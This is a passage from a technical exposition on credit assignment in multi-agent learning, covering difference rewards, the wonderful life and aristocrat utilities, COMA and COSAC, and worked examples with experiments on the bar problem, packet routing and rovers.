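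The two-site example shows the cancellation numerically. Let agent 1's only parameter be its probability of choosing A, and suppose both agents currently choose A half the time. Then ∇ log π is +2 when agent 1 chooses A and −2 when it chooses B. Each row of the table shows the gradient estimate from a single round.

| Agent 1's site | Agent 2's site | Estimate from G | Estimate from G minus agent 2's output alone | Estimate from the reward with the multiplier |
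|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 24 | 4 | 240 |
| A | B | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | A | −30 | −10 | −300 |
| B | B | −12 | −2 | −12 |
| Average | | 3 | 3 | −10.5 |

The first two rewards give the same average estimate, and both make agent 1 more likely to choose A. Single-round estimates range from −30 to 30 with G, but only from −10 to 20 after the subtraction. The reward with the multiplier gives a negative average estimate, so it makes agent 1 less likely to choose A.

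The independence condition needs care when agents act in turn. Li and colleagues trained a system in which a model called the Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a model called the Solver reads it and answers a mathematics question. The Thinker's reward starts from the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver gets when it answers alone. The Solver makes this solo attempt afresh, without seeing the Thinker's text, so the Thinker cannot influence the subtracted score.

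Li and colleagues' results show that an unbiased gradient does not always lead to better performance. Compared with a shared reward under the same training method, the difference reward raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models. But on another test, AMC23, one of those models scored 45% with the difference reward and 57.5% with the shared reward. This is consistent with their theory, which proves that the estimates become less noisy only when the solo score is a better baseline than zero. Their program also reshapes and rescales the difference, so the experiments do not test the theorem on its own.

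Castellini and colleagues extend the derivation to tasks with many rounds, but the extension has a problem. They add up the difference rewards from all later rounds, and in each round they subtract the average G over the actions that agent i's own policy might have taken. Their proof treats the sum of these averages as independent of the agent's first action, but that action can change the later states on which the sum depends.

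Suppose agent i's action today determines whether G is 1 or 0 tomorrow, regardless of what anyone does tomorrow. Tomorrow's difference reward is then either 1 − 1 or 0 − 0, which is zero in both cases, so the agent gets no credit for making the better choice today. The derivation is sound for a single round, but effects on later rounds need separate treatment. The convergence theorem in the same paper relies on this derivation. Even if the theorem held, it would guarantee only a local optimum, so agents could still settle at a poor equilibrium.

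### Other agents' rewards, and the choice of G

One agent's gain can also be another agent's loss, as the earlier example with the bonus of 10 showed, and the loss can be larger than the gain. Suppose each agent in the two-site example now receives G times 10 when the *other* agent is at A. If agent 1 moves from AA to site B, G rises from 12 to 15 and agent 1's reward rises from 120 to 150. Agent 2 stays at A, but its reward falls from 120 to 15. The sum of the two rewards drops from 240 to 165, so an engineer who monitored the total reward would think the system had got worse.

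For programs, this is mostly a nuisance because the rewards have no value in themselves, though a sudden drop that an agent did not cause makes it harder for that agent to learn. If the rewards stand for people's income or comfort, a drop leaves people worse off, and a factored system does not prevent this unless G includes such losses. The same conflict can arise within one agent over time. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a person whose G puts little weight on later years. It may be right for that person to live extravagantly now and be worse off later.

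All of these results take G as given. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a capitalist economy has no global reward of its own. An economist can rate it by average GDP, but that choice comes from outside the economy. Rewards factored for one G can be badly wrong for another. Suppose each agent at site A causes 10 of damage that G leaves out. Output minus damage is −8 at AA, 5 with one agent at each site, and 6 at BB. BB is now the best arrangement, but rewards factored for output alone give each agent a reason to move to A, and better learners will move sooner.

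## Making a factored reward learnable: difference rewards

The team reward gives every agent the right incentives, but agents in a large system have trouble learning from it. Suppose G is the sum of contributions from 100 agents, and each contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Each contribution has a variance of 1/4 and G has a variance of 25, so an agent's own action explains only 1 per cent of the variance of its reward, and the rest is noise from the other agents' choices.

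To learn which of its options adds 1 to G, an agent has to compare average rewards while the other agents change G with a standard deviation of about 5. It needs about 200 trials of each option before the gap of 1 is twice its standard error. With 1,000 agents, it needs about 2,000 trials of each.

If the designer rewards each agent with its own contribution instead, one trial of each option is enough. This reward equals G minus everyone else's contributions, so it is still factored. Difference rewards apply the same idea when G is not a simple sum and no agent has a separate contribution.

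### Measuring signal and noise

Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action compared with everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer defined it in 1999 for a reward U, an action a and a context c as

Λ_U(a, c) = E|U(a′, c) − U(a, c)| / E|U(a, c′) − U(a, c)|

The numerator is the average change in U when the agent's action changes and the context stays the same. The denominator is the average change in U when the context changes and the action stays the same. If U depends only on the agent's own action, the denominator is zero and the learnability is infinite. Wolpert and Tumer call such a reward perfectly learnable.

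Two years later, Wolpert and Tumer turned the ratio over and called it opacity:

Ω_U(a, c) = E[ |U(a, c′) − U(a, c)| / |U(a′, c) − U(a, c)| ]

High opacity means that the other agents affect the reward much more than the agent itself does. Opacity is only roughly the inverse of the 1999 learnability, because it averages a ratio instead of dividing two averages. Wolpert and Tumer proved that the expected opacity limits how close the agent's expected intelligence can be to 1. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) defines opacity more simply, as the variance of the reward when the agent's action is fixed and the others' vary.

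For calculations, the most convenient formula is the one used by Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. It compares two particular options, a and b:

Λ(U; a, b) = |E[U | a] − E[U | b]| / √( Σ_x f(x) Var[U | x] )

The numerator is the gap between the average rewards for the two options. The denominator is the typical spread of the reward for a fixed option, where f(x) is the weight on each option x. In the example with 100 agents, the team reward has a learnability of 1/√24.75, or about 0.2. If both options have equal weight, an agent needs about 8/Λ² trials of each before the gap is twice its standard error. So halving the learnability quadruples the number of trials needed.

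Wolpert showed that a reward with higher learnability than another for every pair of options also gives the agent a higher expected intelligence, once the designer has rescaled it suitably. The rescaling matters because multiplying a reward by 10 leaves its learnability the same but can change how strongly a learner acts on it. The result also assumes that a learner chooses better when its data separate the rewards of its options more clearly, which Wolpert calls the first premise. This premise is reasonable for most learning programs, but nobody can prove it for all of them.

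Noise also causes a problem that more trials cannot solve, because an agent that has learned everything about its reward may still have to act without knowing what the others are doing. In the two-site example, an agent that knows all four values of G will still sometimes choose the wrong site if it cannot see its partner. No factored reward can prevent this, because every factored reward agrees with G about which site is right in each context.

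The designer can reduce both kinds of noise by letting the agent see more of its context. But if agent 1 keeps separate averages for each of agent 2's sites, it must learn four averages instead of two, and an agent that watched 99 others with two options each would have far too many to learn. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that learnability does not account for the extra learning this requires.

### When a reward can depend on the agent's own action alone

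An ideal reward would be both factored and perfectly learnable. There is a simple test for whether such a reward exists:

*An agent can have a factored reward that depends only on its own action exactly when G ranks its actions the same way in every context.*

A reward h(a) that depends only on the agent's own action can satisfy the sign condition if and only if G ranks the actions the same way in every context c. The condition requires h(a) − h(b) to have the same sign as G(a, c) − G(b, c) in every context. Since the sign of h(a) − h(b) does not depend on c, the sign of G(a, c) − G(b, c) cannot either. Conversely, if G ranks the actions the same way in every context, the designer can pick any one context and reward each action with the G it would produce there. This reward depends only on the action and ranks the actions correctly in every context.

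G often fails this test. Suppose two agents each choose a number and G is the product of the two. Agent 1 raises G by choosing a larger number if agent 2 has chosen 3, but a smaller number if agent 2 has chosen −3. No reward based on agent 1's number alone can agree with G in both cases. The two-site example fails for the same reason, since an agent's better site depends on where its partner is.

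Tumer and Wolpert studied a more practical case in which each agent controls one imperfect measuring device and decides whether to include it in a group. The goal is to bring the group's average error as close to zero as possible. A device that reads too high improves a group that reads too low, but it worsens a group that already reads too high if its error is larger than the group's average error. Whether an agent should include its device therefore depends on which devices the other agents include.

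If the agents in the product example may choose only positive numbers, choosing a larger number always raises G, so each agent's own number is a factored reward. The designer cannot get this reward by subtracting a context term from G. When agent 1 moves from 1 to 2, G rises by whatever number agent 2 has chosen, and subtracting a context term does not change the size of that rise. She has to divide G by agent 2's number instead. Subtraction alone gives a perfectly learnable reward only if G is the sum of a part that depends only on the agent and a part that depends only on the others.

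Tumer and Wolpert concluded that a collective cannot, in general, be both factored and perfectly learnable, so they kept the system factored and looked for the subtraction that removes the most noise.

### Building a difference reward

In the two-site example, the designer can find what agent 2 would have produced alone by deleting agent 1 from the record and leaving agent 2 where it is. At AA, this lowers G from 12 to 10, so agent 1's reward is 2, the amount its presence adds to G.

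In general, the designer replaces the agent's action with a fixed value k_i, which Wolpert and Tumer call the clamping parameter, and computes

g_i = G(a, c) − G(k_i, c)

The second term does not contain the agent's actual action a, so it is a context term, and the system is factored for every choice of k_i.

With k_i set to "absent", each agent gets 2 at AA and 1 at BB. At AB, the agent at A gets 10 and the agent at B gets 5. Either agent gains by moving alone from AA or BB, and loses by moving alone from AB. The equilibria are therefore AB and BA, as they are for any factored reward for this G, whereas the equilibrium under the equal split is AA.

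Wolpert and Tumer named this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. They describe clamping an agent to zero as loosely like asking how G would change if the agent "had never existed". The comparison holds the other agents' actions fixed, so if they would have reacted, the designer has to clamp their reactions too.

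In the system of a hundred pairs, the output of the other ninety-nine pairs appears in both terms of the difference reward and cancels. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes this as removing noise and leaving the agent's own signal. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains it with derivatives. A small change in the agent's own action changes G and the difference reward by the same amount, but a small change in another agent's action usually changes the difference reward much less than it changes G.

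The cancellation can also save computation. To reward an agent in one of the hundred pairs, the designer needs only its site's output and what that site would have produced without the agent, so she doesn't have to add up G or broadcast it.

The bar problem has the same advantage. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, each agent picks one of seven nights. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/c), where the constant c sets the attendance at which the bar is most enjoyable. G is the sum over all seven nights. If an agent's night has y visitors, its "absent" reward is

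y·exp(−y/c) − (y − 1)·exp(−(y − 1)/c)

With c = 3, a night is worth about 1.03 with two visitors, 1.10 with three and 1.05 with four. Each agent's difference reward is therefore about 0.08 on a night with three visitors and −0.05 on a night with four. To compute it, an agent needs to know only how many people came on the night it chose.

### Choosing what to clamp to

Every clamping value gives a factored system, but some leave more noise than others. The table shows several rewards for agent 1 in the two-site example. In each joint action, the first letter is agent 1's site and the second is agent 2's. The learnability values are calculated with all other agents choosing at random and agent 1's two sites weighted equally.

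| Agent 1's reward | AA | BA | AB | BB | Learnability, one pair | Learnability, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 12 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Clamped to A | 0 | 3 | 0 | −9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clamped to B | −3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clamped to "absent" | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| G minus its average over agent 1's sites | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

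(The four reward columns are for one pair. With 100 pairs, the team reward also includes the output of the other ninety-nine.)

The gap between agent 1's average rewards at A and B is 3 in every row, so the learnabilities differ only because of noise. With one pair, clamping to A or B is worse than using the team reward. For example, clamping to A makes agent 1's reward at A constant, but its reward at B varies between 3 and −9. With 100 pairs, every clamp does far better than the team reward. An agent needs about 1,200 trials of each site to learn from the team reward, 16 if the clamp is A or B, and 9 if the clamp is "absent".

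"Absent" is often a natural choice because the difference reward then measures what the agent adds. The Groves mechanism in economics uses a similar idea, making each person's payoff reflect their effect on everyone else. But removing the agent may create a very unusual situation, and G there may be a poor guide to the noise in ordinary situations. If a power station had only one operator, the subtracted term would be G for a station that nobody was running.

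The meaning of "clamp to zero" also depends on how the program stores an action. Wolpert and colleagues simulated people who each used three of four music formats, and recorded each person's action as the one format they left out. Setting that record to zero meant that the person left out no format and so used all four, whereas removing the person meant using none. Both resulting rewards were factored, but the one based on clamping to zero led to a higher G.

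The designer can also clamp an agent to an average action. If the agent has three possible actions, she counts it as taking one third of each. The agent could never do this, but the designer uses the average action only to compute the subtracted term. In the two-site example, she would put half of agent 1 at each site. If agent 2 is at A, there are then one and a half agents at A and half an agent at B. Linear interpolation between the known outputs gives 11 for A and 2.5 for B, so the subtracted term is 13.5. This is also the average of 12 and 15, the two values of G that agent 1 could have produced.

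G for the average action equals the average G over the actions if the outputs follow straight lines, but usually not if they follow a curve. Physicists call replacing the actions with their average a mean-field approximation. The mismatch can add noise, but the system stays factored because neither value depends on what the agent actually did. In the bar problem, clamping to the average action gave a higher G than clamping to "absent", but each agent then needed the attendance on all seven nights.

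Wolpert's broader class of difference rewards includes the collapsed utility, which has no clamp. It applies when G can take at most two values in any context as the agent varies its action. The agent gets 1 if it chose an option with the higher value and 0 otherwise. In the two-site example, agent 1 gets 1 for going to the site its partner did not choose. If its partner chooses at random, agent 1 averages 1/2 at either site, so the learnability is zero, even though A gives a higher average G. Wolpert's argument for the collapsed utility assumes that, for any two options, the agent can predict its reward for at least one of them with certainty. This is more likely once the other agents have stopped changing their actions.

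### The aristocrat utility

The last row of the table has the highest learnability of any reward that subtracts a context term from G. Wolpert and Tumer call it the aristocrat utility, because it compares the agent's action with the average action:

g_i = G(a, c) − Σ_b p_i(b) G(b, c)

Here p_i(b) is the probability that agent i chooses option b. When agent 2 is at A and agent 1 chooses each site half the time, the average G is 13.5. Agent 1 therefore gets 12 − 13.5 = −1.5 at A and 15 − 13.5 = 1.5 at B.

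This subtraction is the best one because it leaves the numerator of the learnability formula unchanged and minimises the noise. If each option's G is measured relative to that option's average over contexts, the noise in each context is the weighted mean squared distance between these values and D(c), apart from a constant. A weighted mean minimises this distance, so the best D(c) is the weighted average of G over the agent's options, apart from a constant. The weights are the f(x) in the learnability formula, which the aristocrat utility sets equal to the agent's own probabilities.

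Using the agent's own probabilities causes what Wolpert and Tumer call a self-consistency problem. The designer computes the reward from these probabilities. But when the agent starts learning from the reward, its probabilities change, so the reward is no longer the aristocrat utility for its new behaviour.

The designer can keep recomputing the average, but this makes old rewards hard to compare with new ones. Suppose an agent has three options that give a G of 0, 9 and 12 in a context that never changes. While it chooses at random, the average is 7 and the rewards are −7, 2 and 5. Later it chooses the best option 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The average is now 11.25, so the best option earns only 0.75. If the agent still has the old reward of 2 stored for the second option, it will rank that option above the best one. Trying the second option again would show that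 it is worse, since it now earns −2.25.

Updating the average also means the agent's own reward can't be used to measure progress. A policy's expected aristocrat utility is the average G under that policy minus the same average, so it is zero for every policy. Engineers have to track G to see whether the system is improving.

One way to avoid the problem is to use fixed probabilities, whatever the agent does. In their search experiments, Wolpert and colleagues gave every option the same probability and also used a mean-field approximation. The resulting reward was not the most learnable one for the agents' real behaviour, but it was still factored and did not change as they learned. The wonderful life utility also avoids the problem, because its clamp does not depend on the agent's probabilities.

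### COMA and difference-reward policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods can use the agent's current probabilities more easily. The program collects a batch of rounds, computes every reward in the batch with the same policy, updates the policy and usually throws the batch away, so it doesn't have to compare new rewards with old ones. Subtracting a context term also leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise.

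The best-known method of this kind is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a critic, a learned function that estimates how much total reward the team can expect after a given joint action. Write Q(x, a_i, a_−i) for this estimate, where x is the state, a_i is agent i's action and a_−i is everyone else's. Agent i's learning signal is

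Q(x, a_i, a_−i) − Σ_b π_i(b | x) Q(x, b, a_−i)

This is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G. COMA does not need a formula for G or the ability to rerun a round with a different action, because the critic estimates the values of actions the agent did not take. The critic needs every agent's action as input during training, but the agents can act without the critic afterward.

The critic is hard to train. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that it must represent values over a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five options each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. The correct values also change during training, because Q includes rewards from later rounds, which depend on policies that are still changing.

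Castellini and colleagues avoid the second difficulty by applying the subtraction to the current round's reward instead of to Q. If the designer knows how G depends on the state and the joint action, their method can compute the difference directly. Otherwise, it trains a model to predict G from recorded rounds. The model's target stays fixed as long as the task does, so the model is usually easier to train than a critic. But it still has to predict G for joint actions that the agents may have rarely tried, and the signal can miss an action's effects on later rounds.

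Some designers can actually run the alternatives. Computing a wonderful life reward for each of n agents takes one evaluation of G for what happened and up to n more for the clamped versions. For a team of 100, this could mean 101 simulator runs per round, unless most of G cancels. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a method called C3 that replays the later steps of a task with a different action, using one reward evaluation per replay. Li and colleagues' solo attempts by the Solver take less computation, but they require the Solver to be able to answer without the Thinker.

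Deshmukh and colleagues' own method, COSAC, is for teams whose members act in a fixed order, such as a chain of language models. The term subtracted for each agent is the expected value of G given only the actions taken before its turn. To estimate it, COSAC fits a simple model of G to a batch of recorded rounds, samples actions the later agents might have taken, and scores those imagined rounds with the fitted model. This requires extra runs of the agents' policies, but no further evaluations of G.

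### When the subtracted term is an estimate

Estimation errors do not always make a reward less aligned with G. Suppose the designer measures G correctly but gets the subtracted term wrong. If her estimate depends only on the context, so does the error, and the system stays factored however large the error is.

The error can still make learning slower. In the two-site example, the noise in the aristocrat utility has a variance of 9. If the estimate of the subtracted term has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the variance rises to 109 and the learnability falls from 1 to about 0.29. The agent will still learn the right thing, but it needs about twelve times as many trials.

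A more serious error occurs when the estimate depends on the agent's own action. Suppose an engineer cannot observe what agent 2 would produce alone, so she estimates it using agent 2's share of the current round's output. At AA, she credits agent 2 with half of 12 and gives agent 1 the remaining 6. If agent 1 moves to B, she credits agent 2 with the 10 it produces at A and gives agent 1 the remaining 5. Agent 1's move raised her estimate for agent 2 from 6 to 10, although agent 2 did nothing different. Her method gives the same rewards as the equal split, so both agents will end up at A.

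Similar mistakes can be hard to spot in larger systems. A road planner might use speeds recorded after a lorry joined the road to estimate what traffic would have been like without it. If the lorry slowed everyone down, the subtracted term includes part of that harm, so the lorry's reward does not penalise it for that part.

Errors can also change the ranking when both terms come from a fitted model, as in COMA and COSAC. The reward is then factored with respect to the model's estimate of G, which may rank the options differently from the real G. If the model's estimate of G is always within ε of the true value, its estimate of the gap between two options is off by at most 2ε. It therefore ranks two options correctly whenever the true gap is larger than 2ε, but it can reverse them when the gap is smaller.

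The simplest form of COSAC's model gives each agent's option a score and predicts G by adding the scores. The table shows this model's best fit to the two-site example when each joint action appears equally often in the batch.

| Agent 1's site | Agent 2's site | G | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 12 | 15 |
| A | B | 15 | 12 |
| B | A | 15 | 12 |
| B | B | 6 | 9 |

The model is wrong by 3 in every row, so it is only sure to rank two sites correctly when the true gap between them is larger than 6. When agent 2 is at B, the true gap between agent 1's sites is 9, and the model correctly ranks A higher. When agent 2 is at A, the true gap is only 3, and the model still ranks A higher, although B is better. After subtracting the average, agent 1 gets 1.5 at A and −1.5 at B, wherever agent 2 is. This reward is perfectly learnable, but it cannot be factored, because the better site depends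 on where agent 2 is.

Whether this matters depends on what the agents can see. If agent 1 has to choose without knowing agent 2's site, it cannot adapt its choice to that site. On average, site A raises G by 3 compared with B in this batch, and the fitted model gives exactly that gap, so agent 1's average update is correct. But if agent 2 acts second and sees agent 1 at A, it should go to B, and the model favors A. Deshmukh and colleagues' bound on the error in COSAC's credits depends on how badly the model fits G and falls to zero when the fit is exact.

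The paper also describes a richer model that includes a score for each pair of choices, so it can capture how the value of one agent's action depends on another's. In the two-site example, this model fits G exactly and restores the correct ranking. However, it is larger and needs more data. A team of 16 agents with five options each has 80 individual scores to estimate, but 3,000 scores for pairs.

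## Experiments with team, selfish and difference rewards

The learnability figures for the two-site example assume that the other agents keep choosing at random. In practice all the agents learn at once, so measuring how much a better reward helps requires an experiment. The cleanest experiments give every agent the same learning program and change only the reward. Wolpert, Tumer and their colleagues ran most of the early ones between 1999 and 2008, on simulated tasks they chose themselves. More recent comparisons, such as Li and colleagues' work with pairs of language models, use different tasks and learners, so they cannot confirm the early numbers.

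### The bar problem

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes a version of the bar problem with 168 agents and c = 6, so a night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6). This value peaks at six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as the 42 needed to bring all seven nights to their peak.

The agents learned by trial and error, with the same settings for all three rewards. The selfish reward was an equal share of the value of the agent's night. The table shows G at week 2,000 of a typical run.

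| Reward | Factored? | G at week 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | No | 3.25 |
| Team reward | Yes | 6.01 |
| Clamped to "absent" | Yes | 13.05 |

In the best arrangement, six agents attend on each of six nights, and the other 132 crowd into the remaining night, which is then worthless. Agents with the difference reward found this arrangement.

Selfish agents leave the crowded night because each agent's share, exp(−y/6), is larger on emptier nights. They keep moving until every night has about 24 visitors. An exactly even spread gives a G of 3.08, close to the selfish agents' result. With the difference reward, an agent on the crowded night gets almost 0 and would get about −0.03 if it joined six others on a good night, so it stays. The team reward also favours staying, but the agent has to detect a change of 0.03 in G while the 167 other agents' choices are changing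 G too.

Agents with the team reward eventually found the best arrangement. Averaged over 50 runs, they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In another version, only one night counted towards G, and agents with the team reward needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those with the difference reward. Selfish agents all chose that night, because even a tiny share of its value was better than the zero they would get on any other night. The night would be worth about 15.5 with six visitors and practically nothing with all 168. In both versions, G fell as the selfish agents learned.

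The team reward's disadvantage depends on when G is measured. At week 2,000, G under the team reward is less than half as high as under the difference reward, but by week 6,500 the gap has closed. Wolpert and Tumer later wrote that their earlier bar experiments could show gains of orders of magnitude over the team reward. In this experiment, the difference in learning time comes close to that, but G at week 2,000 differs only by a factor of about two.

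### Comparing clamps

In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer compared the team reward with three difference rewards and left out the selfish reward. The first difference reward clamped the agent to "absent", the second to attending all seven nights, and the third to the average action, which puts one seventh of a visitor on each night. All four rewards are factored, so differences in G had to come from how the agents learned.

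The experiments used 60 agents with c = 3, and the results are averages over 100 runs of 500 weeks. The best possible G is about 6.6, and spreading the agents evenly across the nights gives about 3.4. Agents quickly reached the optimum when their difference reward clamped their action to the average action. Clamping to "absent" worked quite well, while the team reward and clamping to "all nights" did poorly.

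The all-nights clamp shows that subtracting something from G is not enough to make a reward easy to learn from. If the agent attends on Monday, both terms include that visit, so Monday's value cancels, leaving only the effect of one imaginary extra visitor on each of the other six nights. The agent's reward for choosing Monday therefore depends on attendance on every night except Monday, and variation on those six nights adds noise to it.

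Wolpert and Tumer then let each agent choose a set of two to six nights, and raised c to keep the crowding similar. The all-nights clamp improved as the number of nights grew. With six nights it did as well as the average-action clamp, which makes sense because the average action then puts six sevenths of a visitor on every night, close to the one visitor that the all-nights clamp puts there. Performance fell slightly with the clamp to "absent" and much more with the team reward. A clamp seems to work best when it resembles what the agents usually do.

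The experiment did not include the aristocrat utility, only an approximation that clamps each agent's action to the average action. Wolpert and Tumer made the approximation cruder by weighting all options equally, although the agents soon stopped choosing evenly. In the journal version, they tuned exploration separately for each reward in the multi-night comparison and reported the best result for each, so it is less likely that the team reward lost only because its learners had a bad setting. The average-action clamp also worked over the widest range of settings, and its performance fell only when the agents explored so much that they chose almost at random.

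### Packet routing and Braess's paradox

The routing experiments compared difference rewards with shortest-path routing, which engineers already used. A shortest-path router sends its packets along the path that looks shortest for them and ignores the delay this causes other packets, which can lead to Braess's paradox.

Suppose six packets must cross a network, and each can take an upper or a lower path. Each path has a narrow router, which delays every packet by 10 times the number of packets using it, and a slow router, which delays every packet by 50 plus that number. With three packets on each path, each packet's delay is 30 + 53 = 83, and the total is 498. An engineer then adds a fast link that joins the two narrow routers and lets packets skip the slow ones. The link delays each packet by 10 plus the number of packets using it.

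A packet that leaves the upper path for the new link has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But its move adds 10 to the cost of each of the three packets on the lower path, and subtracts only 1 from the cost of each of the two packets still on the upper path. The total cost rises by 26, to 524. Other packets follow until two are on each of the three routes. Each packet then has a cost of 92, and the total is 552. With a factored reward, the first packet would have lost reward by switching to the link, because its move raised the total cost.

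In the simulations, Wolpert and Tumer defined G by the total cost of all traffic, which the routers tried to keep low. Each agent controlled one router's traffic for one destination. It looked up the past situation most like the present one and chose the option with the best estimated reward. Its reward was based on comparing the actual cost of a batch of traffic with the cost after erasing all the traffic to the agent's destination, including traffic other routers had sent there.

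This reward was only approximately factored, because it ignored how one router's choice could change what other routers later learned or make them redirect traffic for other destinations. Wolpert and Tumer called their estimate of the affected traffic rather poor, but they were willing to give up some factoredness for better learnability. If an agent affects some part of the system only slightly, tracking that effect may add more noise than useful information to its reward.

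*Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* reports that average costs were up to 32% higher under shortest-path routing than with the learning routers, which also avoided the paradox. The shortest-path method used the recent load on every router, information the learners lacked, but it was a fixed calculation that did not learn. The 32% gap, which is the largest rather than a typical one, therefore combines the benefit of the reward with the benefit of learning.

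*Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, by Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, credits the approach with a much larger gain, a threefold improvement over the shortest-path routing then used on the internet. That figure comes from a separate experiment with ordinary internet routing as the baseline, whereas the 32% is a gap from an idealised version with full load information.

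### Collecting tokens on a grid

In the bar problem, an agent makes one choice and gets its reward. Tumer and colleagues wanted a task that required agents to plan a sequence of moves, so they placed agents on a grid with tokens of different values. The first agent to enter a square collects its token, and G is the total value collected before time runs out. They described the task as an idealised version of rovers gathering rock samples on Mars.

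A small example from the same paper shows how a selfish reward goes wrong. Two agents have two moves each. Agent 1 can reach a token worth 10 on its second move. Agent 2 can reach the same token on its first move, or go the other way and reach a token worth 5 on its second move.

| What happens | G | Selfish rewards (agent 1, agent 2) | Difference rewards (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 takes the 10 | 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
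| Agent 1 takes the 10, agent 2 takes the 5 | 15 | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

A selfish agent 2 takes the token worth 10. Its difference reward for doing so is 0, because agent 1 would have collected that token anyway. This 0 is the sum of +10 on the first move and −10 on the second, when agent 1 reaches an empty square. An agent that looked only at its immediate reward would still take the token, so the agents needed a learning method that adds up rewards over a sequence of moves.

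The first full experiment had 10 agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with 10 moves per round and 1,000 rounds of training. Selfish agents collected less than agents moving at random, because they all headed for the most valuable tokens. Agents with the team reward also got worse at first, but recovered and then improved slowly. Agents with either the "absent" clamp or an approximate aristocrat utility were almost optimal.

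Tumer and colleagues tested larger groups, up to 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid, keeping about ten squares per agent and lengthening the rounds to match. The selfish and team rewards gave acceptable results with very few agents and quickly got worse results as the group grew, while the "absent" clamp kept working.

The aristocrat utility is the most learnable difference reward in theory, but the approximation used in the experiments did no better than the clamp to "absent". Computing it properly would have meant averaging over every sequence of moves an agent might have made, and with four directions and ten moves there are more than a million. Tumer and colleagues instead averaged over only the four directions available at the current step and treated them as equally likely.

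Tumer and Agogino repeated the test with five rewards, groups of 40 and 100 agents, and three layouts of tokens. They said they knew of no standard benchmark and had invented layouts to illustrate the learning problems. The first layout put the most valuable tokens in one corner, with a smaller cluster near the starting point and little of value elsewhere. Selfish agents again did worse than random movement, and clamping to the average action came close to the optimum. With 100 agents, this clearly beat clamping to "absent".

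In another layout, token values rose gradually towards the corner. Selfish agents with the same reward and learning program did much better there, because those that missed the best tokens still picked up good ones nearby. They did worse again when valuable patches were scattered at random with empty stretches between them. The difference rewards worked well in all three layouts, so the invented corner layout does not explain their whole advantage, though it makes the selfish reward look especially bad.

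The gradual layout also shows the difference between misalignment and noise. It made the task easier, and agents with the team reward collected somewhat more than before. But Tumer and Agogino report that these agents did not even learn to walk in the right direction in the time available. Their reward favoured the right direction, but they could not detect this among the effects of everyone else's movements.

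### Rovers and slightly misaligned rewards

Training runs like these measure factoredness and learnability only indirectly, through their combined effect on G. In their rover experiments, Agogino and Tumer measured the two properties directly, then trained the agents to check the predictions. The simulated rovers moved through a continuous space and sometimes failed to carry out their chosen movements correctly. The experiments used a fixed environment and a harder one that changed.

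The selfish reward, which scores a rover's observations as if it were alone, is very easy to learn from because other rovers cannot affect it. Whether it agrees with G depends on where the other rovers are. Suppose G counts only the best observation of each rock. A rover alone in a region raises both its own reward and G by driving up to a rock. If another rover is already examining that rock closely, the second rover to arrive raises its own reward but adds nothing to G. It may lower G if it has left a rock that no other rover is observing.

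They also used the analysis to design new rewards for rovers that could observe only part of their surroundings, and reported that these combined the best properties of the traditional rewards. A rover that sees only its neighbours cannot work out exactly what the whole team would have achieved without it. It can work this out for the rovers in view, but the resulting reward will be wrong whenever a rover out of view is at the same rock. In exchange, the rovers out of view add no noise to the reward.

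Whether such a compromise helps depends on how much training the agents get. Suppose an agent faces a hundred distinguishable situations, with two options in each. One reward has no noise but favours the worse option in ten of the situations. With this reward, the agent gets ninety right after a single trial of each option and never improves. A second reward is factored but has a learnability of 0.2, like the team reward with 100 agents in the earlier example. If the noise is roughly normal, an agent using this reward gets about 67 situations right after 10 trials of each option, ninety after about 82, and 98 after 200. The misaligned reward is therefore better for any training run shorter than about 82 trials per option, provided that mistakes are equally bad in every situation.

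There is much less reason to accept some misalignment if a good difference reward is available. The aristocrat utility has a learnability of 1 in the two-site example. With that learnability, the factored reward overtakes the misaligned one after only four trials of each option.

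## When one agent's action changes what others do later

A difference reward is factored only if the agent cannot influence the term the designer subtracts. This is easy to arrange when all agents act once, at the same moment. In a system that keeps running, other agents react to what one agent did, so the record of their behaviour contains part of that agent's influence. Clamping only the agent's own action therefore leaves that influence in the subtracted term.

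### The copying example

Agent 1 sets x to 0 or 1, and agent 2 then sets y to the same value. The only joint actions that can occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). G is 4 for the first and 5 for the second, so agent 1 should choose 1. The formula for G also gives a value of 8 for (0, 1), but that joint action never occurs.

| Agent 1's choice | G | Reward if x is clamped to 0 | Reward if x and y are clamped to 0 | Reward if x is clamped to 0 and y to 1 |
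|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (so y = 0) | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
| 1 (so y = 1) | 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

If the designer clamps only x, the subtracted term is G(0, y). Because agent 2 copies agent 1, this term is 4 when agent 1 chooses 0 and 8 when it chooses 1. Choosing 1 therefore raises G by 1 but lowers agent 1's reward by 3. Because the example has no noise, agent 1 needs to try each option only once to learn the wrong choice.

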